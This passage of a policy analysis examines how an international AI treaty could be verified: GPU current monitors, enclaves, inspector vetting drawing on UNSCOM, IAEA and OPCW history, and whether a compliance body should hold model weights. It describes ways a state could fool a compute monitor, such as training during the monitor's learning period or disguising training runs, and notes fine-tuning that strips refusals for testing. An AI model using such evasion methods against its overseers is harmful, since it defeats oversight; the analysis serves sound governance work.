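In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that a GPU draws, which contains no readable data about the model. He recorded 23.4 hours of current and taught a monitor to recognize permitted work, in this case idling and running finished models. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which the chip was secretly training, including when he used five methods to disguise it. This test addresses a gap noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reported that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers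 against deliberate evasion.

It is one laboratory study, though, and the operator could cheat in an obvious way, by training a model while the monitor is learning what normal work looks like. The monitor can then miss later training, so inspectors would have to supervise the learning period. Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of the 30,000 chips at State A's military site had the same rate, the body would receive about 80,000 false alarms a day. It would need to look for patterns across many chips, which would be harder because some permitted work, such as weather simulation, resembles training.

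### The warhead precedent

The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked through the Trilateral Initiative on ways to place material from nuclear weapons under IAEA inspection. Inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium of the kind used in weapons, but a full radiation reading could have revealed classified details of weapon design.

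An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. In checks on containers of plutonium, a detector took the reading inside a shielded housing, and a computer compared it with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass and a mix of isotopes typical of weapons.

The owner of the plutonium worried that the equipment might store the reading, while the inspectors worried that the owner had rigged it to give a pass. Baker and colleagues suggest addressing the same worries about AI sensors by using simple, published designs that both sides vet and by taking apart some devices at random.

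The partners in the Trilateral Initiative made real technical progress, but the two governments never put the system into use. Their task was also easier than checking AI, because a detector can read the isotopes in a container, whereas a file of weights doesn't contain the number of operations used to produce it. Even then, a pass showed only what was in the container that the owner had presented.

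### Who vouches for the chips, and who writes the test

Trask and colleagues say that enclaves protect their users as long as the chip maker and the company hosting the machine do not work together against them. That assumption is safe enough between two businesses, but in a treaty dispute a government might order both companies to do so. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American, so China would have to trust that Washington would never make one of them certify a false chip. The United States would have the same doubt about a test on Huawei's chips in China. Researchers have also repeatedly broken enclaves' protections, especially when they had physical access to the machine.

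Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because every enclave would hold the weights and a thief would only have to break one. The added risk of a leak may be acceptable for a test that a company wants to publicise, but it outweighs the benefit for a military model.

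Imamura suggests that a neutral company with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud provider, host the enclave. In a dispute between the United States and China, this would rule out the largest providers, since nearly all are American or Chinese. Harack prefers a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The developer's own hardware would produce commitments as it ran, and the checking would happen later in the neutral centre. This seems the most promising arrangement for rival states, but they would have to trust the centre with copies of their most sensitive files. Harack considers today's enclaves good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets.

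The parties would also have to agree on what the code tests. A program can check that a score is below 20%, but people have to choose the questions and justify 20% as the danger line. A state that expects to fail will dispute both. A body that received only verdicts might spend less time on secrecy and much more on drafting technical standards, which would need regular revision as training methods changed. Outsiders could look for mistakes in published code, which they could not do with a closed panel's reasoning. But the questions would have to stay secret, so someone would still need clearance to write and review them.

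None of these methods can find an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that its owner can later show that the traffic matches the declared work. It does not cover undeclared computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that to enforce a limit, a verifier must account for all computing power above it, though its analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Tracking chips requires inventories and inspections, which disclose information.

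### Which parts of State A's claim it could prove

State A says that it made a particular model with 10^25 operations and that nothing else took place. State A could prove some parts of this claim much better than others.

- That the tested model is the declared one. State A could show this with a commitment and an enclave, if State B accepted the chip.
- That making the declared model took about 10^25 operations. State A could support this by letting a neutral centre repeat a sample, provided it had kept its snapshots and data. The possibility of a secret model helping to write the data would remain.
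- That the declared site did no more than that. The count of 3,300 chips already rules out 10^26 operations there, and cryptography adds little.
- That the army's 30,000 chips trained nothing. State A could show this for future work by accepting sensors or recorded traffic at the site. It could do so for the period in dispute only if the equipment had been there at the time.
- That no third site exists. State A could not prove this by any of these methods.

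For the army's site, Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option that doesn't require seeing the work. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the constant data exchange that a large training run needs. At the rate assumed for State A's chips, one group could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 100 days, less than a two-hundredth of the 9 × 10^25 that State B says are missing. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology could do this with minor changes, although inspectors would need physical access to confirm that nobody had reconnected the groups.

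State A would have to accept that limit before the next run. For the run State B has already complained about, the main evidence from the military site would be whatever logs State A's army chose to keep, unless State A had lodged commitments to those logs while the chips were running.

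## Whether international staff can be cleared and trusted

If State A's army kept its logs, someone from the compliance body would have to read them, and would then know things that State B's intelligence service would like to know. A body that keeps secrets therefore needs staff whom rival governments both trust with them. It would need fewer such people if it published its findings for outside review, and fewer still if it could check compliance without seeing the secret information, but it would need some in either case.

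### Who decides that a person may see secrets

A clearance is a formal decision, after vetting, that a person may receive information up to a stated level. The OPCW clears its own staff. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs, and each employee signs a secrecy agreement. Staff who need Highly Protected material must also get written permission, case by case. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state. This rule does not require the state's consent, though the treaty separately lets a state refuse individual inspectors.

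An international organisation has no police force or intelligence service, so it can't investigate a recruit's debts and foreign contacts as a government would. The OPCW therefore relies more on supervision after hiring. It trains staff repeatedly, logs each time someone opens a confidential file, and includes how well staff protect secrets in their performance reviews.

NATO and the European Union leave most of the vetting to the home state. Each state's national security authority investigates its own citizens, and the other members accept the result, a practice called mutual recognition. This works because the members have similar standards and largely the same adversaries, though it sometimes fails. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm, a former head of security at the defence ministry who had handled NATO documents, of spying for Russia. The method has a more basic flaw between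 rivals, because a Chinese clearance certifies that its holder is loyal to China, which would worry Washington if that person sought access to an American data centre.

The host state can also decide for itself whether to approve each visitor. A US regulation that FindLaw reproduces covers IAEA representatives who visit American nuclear companies. The NRC first confirms in writing that a named individual represents the IAEA and may make the visit. The company must then show that person classified national security information relevant to the visit, but the authorisation does not cover "Restricted Data", the separate American category for nuclear weapons secrets. The company may hand over copies of documents if the NRC has authorised it and the copies are marked for release to the IAEA. It must keep records for five years showing which documents it released and when. If something leaked, the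 United States would know who had seen it. But a government could delay an inspection by processing the paperwork slowly.

Under *Article X* of MIRI's draft treaty, a majority of the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The state concerned must grant access within 24 hours. The inspectors are officials of the treaty's agency, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must have approved them. Two hostile governments would rarely agree on names in a day, so the agency must work with them to maintain lists of approved inspectors. A state can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

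In the dispute over the training run, State A and State B might both accept an engineer from Brazil and another from Switzerland. This seems the best of the four methods for rival states, because neither government has to trust the other's vetting. But the article sets no minimum length for a list, so State A could approve only three people, all of whom might turn out to be busy. The article also allows the Council to act on the agency's own analysis, without a request from any state. In that case, only the inspected state would have to approve the team.

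| Who decides | Where it has worked or might work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Treaties whose members mostly trust its staff | It cannot investigate recruits as a government can |
| The home state | Alliances such as NATO | Vetting certifies loyalty to the wrong government |
| The host state | Visits to particular sites | The host can delay, or exclude whole categories of information |
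| Both disputing states | Rivals who can agree on third-country experts | Either can shrink the list |

The IAEA's experience suggests that a state can do a lot of damage by refusing staff. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Together with an earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to Axios' *IAEA* (2023). World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* notes that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed this, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision as disproportionate. An AI body would start with fewer qualified people. A treaty could let each state refuse, say, one name in five without giving a reason, and require it to justify any further refusals before a panel.

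### How the United States used UNSCOM

Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would help foreign governments attack him was partly justified. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used the commission's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month.

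The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. It reportedly gave the commission's chairman and his American deputy whatever concerned prohibited weapons, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq, saying the same people guarded both the weapons and the regime. They were right that this made the two kinds of information hard to separate, but the United States didn't have to keep what it had no mandate to collect.

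The Washington Post reported a different operation in March. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras to its Baghdad office, and the American technicians who installed it in 1996 hid antennas inside without UNSCOM's knowledge. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with prohibited weapons. The evidence came from unnamed American officials, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan and two successive heads of UNSCOM denied knowing of such an operation. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

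Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, so the reports did not end them, but they made it much harder to send the same commission back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its organisational plan, United Nations (2000), changed the terms on which people worked there:

- Most staff became UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government.
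- Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.
- Outside specialists had to complete UNMOVIC's own training before they could join a list of reserve inspectors, and worked on UN contracts.
- Staff shared the sites and timing of inspections, and the data behind them, only with those who needed to know.

The commission's chairman, Hans Blix, said that anyone who followed instructions from their own government would be dismissed at once, RFE/RL reported. Governments would also give UNMOVIC intelligence, but "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only", although officials could discuss a tip to clarify it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. UNMOVIC's budget came from Iraqi oil sales and no longer depended on governments' contributions, according to its *Basic facts*.

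An AI body should copy most of this, though it is hard to tell how well it worked because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. Under the one-way rule, State B may stop sending tips if it reports a military site and hears nothing for a year. Even a request for clarification can reveal information. If the body asks State B whether its engineer meant the north or the south building, State B learns that there are two.

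Employment contracts alone would also not have stopped the hidden antennas, which were in the equipment. An AI body would depend far more on equipment than UNSCOM did, because many of the proposed checks use sensors and network taps. If State B's engineers built the device that monitored State A's cluster, State A would have reason to worry even if the inspectors were loyal. The staff who choose, build and repair such devices would need clearances at least as strict as those of the people who read the logs, and State A would need to be able to take some of the devices apart.

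### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In May 2025, two experienced IAEA inspectors accidentally took papers describing the design of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency promptly returned them and said that nothing had been compromised. Iran accused the agency of leaking the information to Israel and the United States to support their June air strikes, and withdrew the two inspectors' authorisation in August, according to FDD's *Grossi Urges Iran to Allow Renewed Nuclear Inspections* (2025).

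Iran made a more serious allegation in June. TASS relayed a report by the Iranian news agency Fars, citing a source in Iranian intelligence, that the IAEA had secretly given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran said it learned about the letters from Israeli documents its agents had obtained. Grossi thought some of the material Iran claimed to have seized seemed to concern Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. So Iran may well have had real documents, but that doesn't show they supported its allegation against the agency.

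The first files Iran published concerned Grossi's contacts with Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli representative to the agency. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* reports that they included a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016. The Jerusalem Post found public records of visits, routine letters and some of Zafary-Odiz's personal emails in the published material, but nothing to show that Grossi had abandoned neutrality. An Israeli newspaper is hardly disinterested, but diplomats routinely ask officials of international organisations for meetings, so such a request is very weak evidence of spying.

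The accusations continued in 2026. In March, Iran's mission in Vienna objected to Grossi's public remarks about where Iran's nuclear material and facilities were and warned against unauthorised disclosure, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. In September, after the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Grossi had turned technical reporting into a justification for war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). In November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, and the IAEA did not immediately respond, according to CNC TV Granma's *Irán acusa a la OIEA de compartir información con sus adversarios*.

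Iran has shown publicly that two inspectors mishandled some papers and that Grossi spoke openly about matters it considers confidential. It has not shown that anyone at the agency gave secrets to Israel or the United States. The lack of public proof doesn't rule this out, since the heads of UNSCOM said they had known nothing about the hidden antennas. But the accusation can do damage whether or not it is true. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons, according to IAEA (2025). Boston 25 News' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that, as of November 2026, the agency had inspected only one Iranian facility since the June 2025 war, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Iran's main stated reason is the threat of further attack, and distrust of the agency makes limiting inspections easier to defend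 at home.

Iran's complaint in September was about how other governments used reports that the agency was entitled to write, so better vetting would not answer it. Similarly, if an AI body announced that a state had failed to explain 30,000 chips at a particular site, a rival might bomb the site even though the body's staff had done nothing wrong. This is another reason to keep locations out of findings.

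### Spying on the body itself

Outsiders can also steal secrets without recruiting anyone. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked beside its headquarters in The Hague. In 2023 the International Criminal Court reported a cyberattack that it believed was espionage. Inspected states may also steal secrets. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, the IAEA told its members in 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents some years earlier.

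Leaks are hard to trace when several intelligence services may already be in the network, and this affects trust in staff. State A might blame an honest inspector for something State B's hackers stole, or an inspector who did leak might blame the hackers. The OPCW's log of every access helps narrow the search only if thieves cannot edit it. An AI body could lodge a cryptographic commitment to each day's log with several member states, which would expose any later change.

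### What happens after a leak

Under the OPCW's policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach of confidentiality, whatever the motive or the consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure also breaks the rules, even if nothing gets out. Suppose an AI body had the same procedures, and an inspector who had read State A's training code left to join a developer in State B. A year later, State A recognises its own method in that developer's new model.

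1. State A complains in writing. The Director-General must look into it, and decides whether there is enough evidence, if true, for a reasonable person to conclude that somebody broke the rules.
2. If there is, he tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, examines documents and interviews staff. He could suspend a serving employee or stop their pay in the meantime, but this inspector has already left.
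3. He writes a full report for those involved, and a version without the confidential details that any member may request.
4. If the report finds against the former inspector, the Director-General can censure him in writing, bar him from working for the organisation again, and take away financial entitlements such as those in its staff savings fund.
5. For a serious breach that caused damage, he can also lift the inspector's immunity, the legal protection from national courts that international officials have for their work, so that a court can try him.

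If State A is dissatisfied with the report, it can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission. Governments nominate the commission's 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, but the members serve as individuals. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding ruling in a dispute between two states if both agreed to that in advance, but State A's dispute is partly with the organisation itself.

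The procedure gives State A little beyond a careful investigation. Lifting immunity achieves nothing unless a court has jurisdiction and a law to apply. Under the OPCW's policy, states should start proceedings in such a case, but each state decides whether its courts can hear it. The policy sets no national penalties or compensation. Here State B would be responsible for starting proceedings, and its industry has gained from the leak. If the inspector had moved to a country outside the treaty, the organisation could only try to persuade that country to act.

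Disclosure would also be hard to prove. A stolen document has marks and an access record, but a training method that an engineer remembers leaves no trace, and State B's developer could say that its own researchers had the same idea. A treaty could require every party to make disclosure by former staff a crime for its citizens and residents. That would help against someone who sold a document, but seldom against someone who used what he had learned.

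### Pay, departures and what people remember

AI makes the staffing problem worse, partly because of pay. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who analysed arms control data at a workshop at Uppsala University, estimate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They estimate that senior engineers on the most advanced AI models earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that arms control bodies have mostly recruited from fields that, unlike machine learning, offer few private-sector alternatives.

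The inspector in State A's case would earn $3 million a year with his new employer, or $250,000 in his first month, so losing his savings at the organisation might not deter him for long.

Matching industry pay for fifty engineers, at $1 million each, would cost $50 million a year, a twentieth of the value of the chips that State B alleges State A used for a single run. Governments would find it awkward to pay an inspector several times as much as the head of the organisation, and smaller members would object to the cost. But if members refuse, the body will probably have to borrow experts from companies and national agencies, and will then have the same staffing problem as UNSCOM.

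Higher pay could also strengthen the penalties for leaks. If the body paid $1 million a year but held back 30% until five years after an employee left, someone who stayed seven years would have $2.1 million at stake, a much stronger reason to keep secrets than a letter of censure. The body would need a fair way to decide who forfeited the money, preferably through independent arbitrators, so that it couldn't use the threat of forfeiture to silence critics.

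The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives expertise away. At an AI body, a similar limit would also send everyone who had seen developers' secrets back to the job market, where a developer's competitors would be the most likely employers. Permanent jobs would reduce these departures, but the same researchers estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspectors who never worked in the industry would gradually lose the ability to judge its work.

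A paid waiting period might be a reasonable compromise. An inspector who had read training code could receive a salary for two years after leaving, provided he did not work for a developer during that time. By then, much of what he knew would be out of date. The restriction would need support in national law, since California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

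Companies would also worry about where inspectors had worked before. The people best able to understand a leading developer's code have often worked for one of its rivals and may hope to go back. Someone who has never trained a large model is a safer choice but may miss a forbidden technique. The body could have one inspector check the data and another the training settings, so that neither learned the whole method. This would make theft harder, but it would also make it easier to miss a breach that shows only when the data and settings are examined together.

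Inspectors can't give back what they learn from reading code, even if they can return documents, as the IAEA could return the Fordow papers to Iran. The compliance body should therefore send people to read code only when the question can't be answered using a secure enclave.

### Whistleblowers and people who sell information

The body wants some people to break their promises of secrecy. State B's engineer almost certainly signed an agreement with State A's army. Article X would void any part of such an agreement that forbids reporting a violation, and it would protect the engineer, his family and his close associates. Parties would have to offer asylum, provide travel documents and prevent retaliation. The agency would have to run confidential reporting channels, which could also be anonymous, and could disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. These protections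 would do little for the engineer while he was still inside State A, because State A would have to enforce the ban on retaliation against its own officials.

The draft protects people who report in good faith to the agency or to any party. This is sensible for an engineer who doesn't trust the agency, but it could also cover an inspector who took State A's files straight to State B and called them evidence of a breach. The agency's own staff should therefore have a narrower right. They could report to the agency and, if it ignored them, to a small independent panel cleared to read the evidence. Without such a panel, an inspector who believed his superiors had buried a finding could only stay silent or leak it, as happened at the OPCW over its investigation in Douma, Syria.

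Governments will also offer money. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that Iran had written to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and had stressed the need for confidentiality in the agency's work. The reward was open to anyone, but its size shows how much a state will pay. An inspector at the top of the pay range estimated above would take more than 150 years to earn that much. The United States could say that it was paying whistleblowers and Iran could say that the United States was bribing spies, and the two would be hard to distinguish under a treaty that encouraged reports to individual governments. The treaty might require that only the body pay rewards for reporting a breach, and only after confirming the report.

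### Letting the parties inspect each other

Two rival states can avoid having to clear and trust international staff by sending their own inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to trust a neutral official, because each assumed the visitors worked for the other's government and decided what to let them see on that basis.

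Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. These figures show what governments chose, not what worked best, and two states have little reason to pay for an organisation. Still, the figures suggest that a treaty between only the United States and China would probably follow the Votkinsk model and use the parties' own inspectors.

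Under mutual inspection, State A's military logs would be read by State B's officers rather than by a Brazilian and a Swiss engineer. State A would probably refuse. Mutual inspection works much better for things an outsider can observe from a fixed spot, such as trucks at a gate or a sealed limit on the connections between groups of chips, than for reading files.

It also puts other countries at a considerable disadvantage. Thirty states would need 435 bilateral arrangements to inspect one another, and most of them have no large data centres to offer for inspection in return. They would have to rely on what the two main powers chose to tell them. Findings would also carry less weight, since State B would both make the accusation and supply the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat makes findings harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and propose a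 new organisation for AI rather than an extension of the IAEA.

As a partial compromise, the chemical weapons treaty lets a state that requests a challenge inspection of another send an observer, if the inspected state agrees. The requesting state is fully responsible for protecting whatever the observer learns and must have penalties in place for disclosing it. For inspections between the two main powers, an AI treaty could instead let a third country send an observer, who would watch how the inspectors worked but not read the files. The observer could tell the other parties that the inspection had taken place and whether the host had blocked any part of it.

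## Whether the body should ever hold model weights

An inspector might memorise a training method, but nobody can memorise a large model's weights, so a thief has to copy the file or train another model to imitate it. The compliance body therefore has to decide how much access to the file it should have. Its options range from custody, which means holding a usable copy of the weights or the means to unlock one, to holding only the file's fingerprint.

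### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | What the body could test | Who could steal the model | If the owner's state left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy at the body's own facility | Anything, at any time, including how the model behaves after further training | The body's staff, the country that hosts it, or hackers | The body would still have a working copy |
| Encrypted copy, with the key split among the parties | The same, once enough key holders agreed | Enough key holders acting together, or a thief with access while the file was open | The remaining holders might still be able to open it |
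| Test at a data centre that the body monitors | The same, while the model was there | The centre's operator, or the country it stands in | The owner would take the file home |
| Test on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer's machines and rules allowed | Visitors, who would struggle to carry out so large a file | Visits would stop |
| Remote queries | Answers to questions | Somebody who sent enough questions to train an imitation | The developer would cut the connection |
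| Commitment only | Whether a given file is the declared one | Nobody | The body could still recognise the file if it turned up elsewhere |

Testers who have a model's weights can train it further, which matters because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who can only ask questions may mistake a refusal for inability. Further training can remove the refusals, so the tester can see what the model can do.

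Remote queries leave the developer in control of the machine that answers, so the developer could secretly substitute a tamer model. They don't rule out theft either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to train its own models on OpenAI's answers, a technique called distillation.

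Treaty drafters have given too little attention to the last column of the table. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, against 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing state must disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or move them abroad under the control of the treaty's Executive Council. The draft also mentions stronger deterrents, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These measures cover only hardware. If State A withdrew while the body held its weights, it would demand during the notice period that the body destroy them. The body could delete its copy in front of witnesses, but it couldn't prove that nobody had made another. The other parties might not want the weights deleted at all, since they would have a strong reason to study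 the existing models of a state that was leaving to build more powerful ones.

### Splitting the key

The body could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders so that none of them could decrypt the weights alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key this way in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer, which has the weights anyway, picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. It gives one point on the line to each holder:

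- State A receives the point at x = 1, where y = 47.
- State B receives the point at x = 2, where y = 52.
- The body receives the point at x = 3, where y = 57.

Any two points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross x = 0 anywhere. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.) If the developer uses a parabola instead, recovering the key takes three points, so a treaty could give one point to each of five holders and require any three of them to cooperate.

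Splitting the key among five holders, so that any three shares can reconstruct it, makes theft harder. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share to a spy, and the thefts are independent, the chance of a thief collecting at least three shares is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key holder. The thefts would probably not be independent, though, since an intelligence service that can get into one foreign ministry can probably get into several.

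The difficult decision is whether the other holders can open the file without State A. If the system always requires State A's share, State A can refuse when the body wants to look. If it doesn't, any three other holders can open the file over State A's objection, so split-key escrow amounts to custody with access decided by the holders' vote. Before it signs, State A will check how many of those holders are friendly to it.

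Dividing access to the file among five holders makes withdrawal somewhat easier to handle. If three of the five destroy their shares, the other two can't open the file. State A could destroy its own share and persuade two others to do the same, although it would have to take their word that they had kept no copies.

Splitting the key mainly protects a model between tests. To run the model, a machine has to decrypt it, so the body would still need an enclave or a well-guarded building. The holders would also have to check that the encrypted file contained the declared model, because State A could otherwise deposit a terabyte of random numbers. Escrow therefore suits old models that the body expects to open rarely or never.

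### What the body would gain from a copy

Under *Article XIII* of MIRI's draft treaty, the body may require tests of models produced by declared training. Its officials run the tests, either at its facilities or at chip clusters it monitors. Other parties may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results, but they get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. The article leaves open whether the body may keep a model after testing it, so it would allow either permanent or temporary custody.

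The drafters want these tests mainly to learn how capable a model can become with a given amount of computing, so that the treaty's thresholds can be adjusted to match. They note that a new way of prompting might make an old model perform much better. This possibility is the best argument for the body holding model weights. A model that passed a safety test for help with biological weapons in March might fail it in December, and the body could not repeat the test if the developer had deleted the weights by then.

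Holding a copy of the weights would also make the body independent of the developer. A developer that hosts a test knows when it will take place and can delay it by saying that its machines are busy. With its own copy, the body could test whenever it liked without revealing anything about its questions. Testers who can only send questions can try only a limited number, and their own assumptions influence which ones they write. A copy would remove these limits, but so would a visit to a monitored data centre.

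A commitment would expose later swaps of the weights as reliably as a copy. The advantage of a copy is that it preserves the weights if the developer loses or destroys the original.

Article XIII also contains an exception that would worry any state asked to hand over its best model. The body's Director-General may share "detailed information" with the parties or the public if he thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Presumably this excludes weights, because the preceding paragraph promises that parties won't gain access to each other's models, but the drafters should say so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this clause and the treaty's restrictions on information, but answer that the IAEA's confidentiality rule has not stopped it from publishing detailed reports. That is true, but the IAEA's reports don't contain anything like model weights,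 which a reader could run.

The same objection applies to one of the drafters' precedents for the tests. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry lets an analyst judge a missile but not launch it, whereas an official with a copy of a model has the model itself.

### One target for every thief

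Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a 5% chance a year of losing their best model to a spy. Together they would lose about one model every two years. If a compliance body with equally good security also held all ten, the expected loss would almost double, to about one model a year. Worse, there would be a 5% chance each year of losing all ten at once, which was practically impossible before.

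In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not get them back. A treaty body would choose its staff more carefully, but it could not reverse a leak either.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, gives a way to judge how good the security would have to be. It defines five levels according to the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

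1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable intelligence services
5. the operations to which those services give top priority

A building that held the best models from the United States, China and other countries would be a top-priority target for several intelligence services, so the body would need security level 5 from the day it opened. The RAND researchers thought developers would need years of work, and help from national security agencies, to reach that level.

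A national laboratory can call on its country's police, counter-intelligence service and army, while a treaty body would depend on its host country for protection. A good host can help a great deal, as the Netherlands did when it caught Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW. But a small host might not be able to keep out the most capable services, and a powerful host would be among the states most likely to steal the weights.

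Some things have improved since 2024. In November of that year, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of enclave-based model tests to be available soon, and AVERI's test of Google's Gemini has since shown that outsiders can examine a commercial model this way. In 2025 Anthropic said that it had begun to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. But the dispute over DeepSeek suggests that guarding the weights is no longer enough, because a rival may be able to learn a good deal from a model's answers. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and that doubt still stands.

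Even advocates of a strict treaty seem to recognise the problem. Scher and colleagues sketch stages that might lead up to their agreement. In the second, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location of the data centres, but not the weights or algorithms.

### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

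RAND's levels describe the attacker, while Hurel and colleagues examine what each kind of access would let an attacker do. Their Access–Risk Matrix, developed with input from 39 experts, rates most combinations of kinds of access and kinds of risk as low, medium or high. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table below shows the rows and columns most relevant to custody.

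| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run it | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

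A body with its own copy of the weights would have every kind of access in the table at once and indefinitely. The risks of theft and accidental exposure, both rated high, would last as long as it kept the copy. Tampering matters less than its rating suggests, because the body would be altering a separate copy. Users would be at risk only if that copy went back into service.

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, are a useful guide to where precautions should go, but they aren't measurements. The work, which Google supported, considers independent evaluators and leaves out government regulators. An evaluator who steals a model would lose his business and probably be prosecuted, whereas an official who steals one for his own government might be rewarded. A treaty body should therefore probably treat several of the medium ratings as high.

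The report's recommended controls would carry over fairly well. They include workspaces from which testers can't export files, enclaves for access to weights, session logs, and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The contractual measures are the weakest in a treaty, because a company can sue an evaluator for keeping a file but would have little recourse against a foreign government.

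### Making the file too slow to steal

The size of the weights helps protect them from theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the only cable out of the building carries at most 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used its whole capacity would need 1,000 days to send the file, by which time the model would be nearly three years old.

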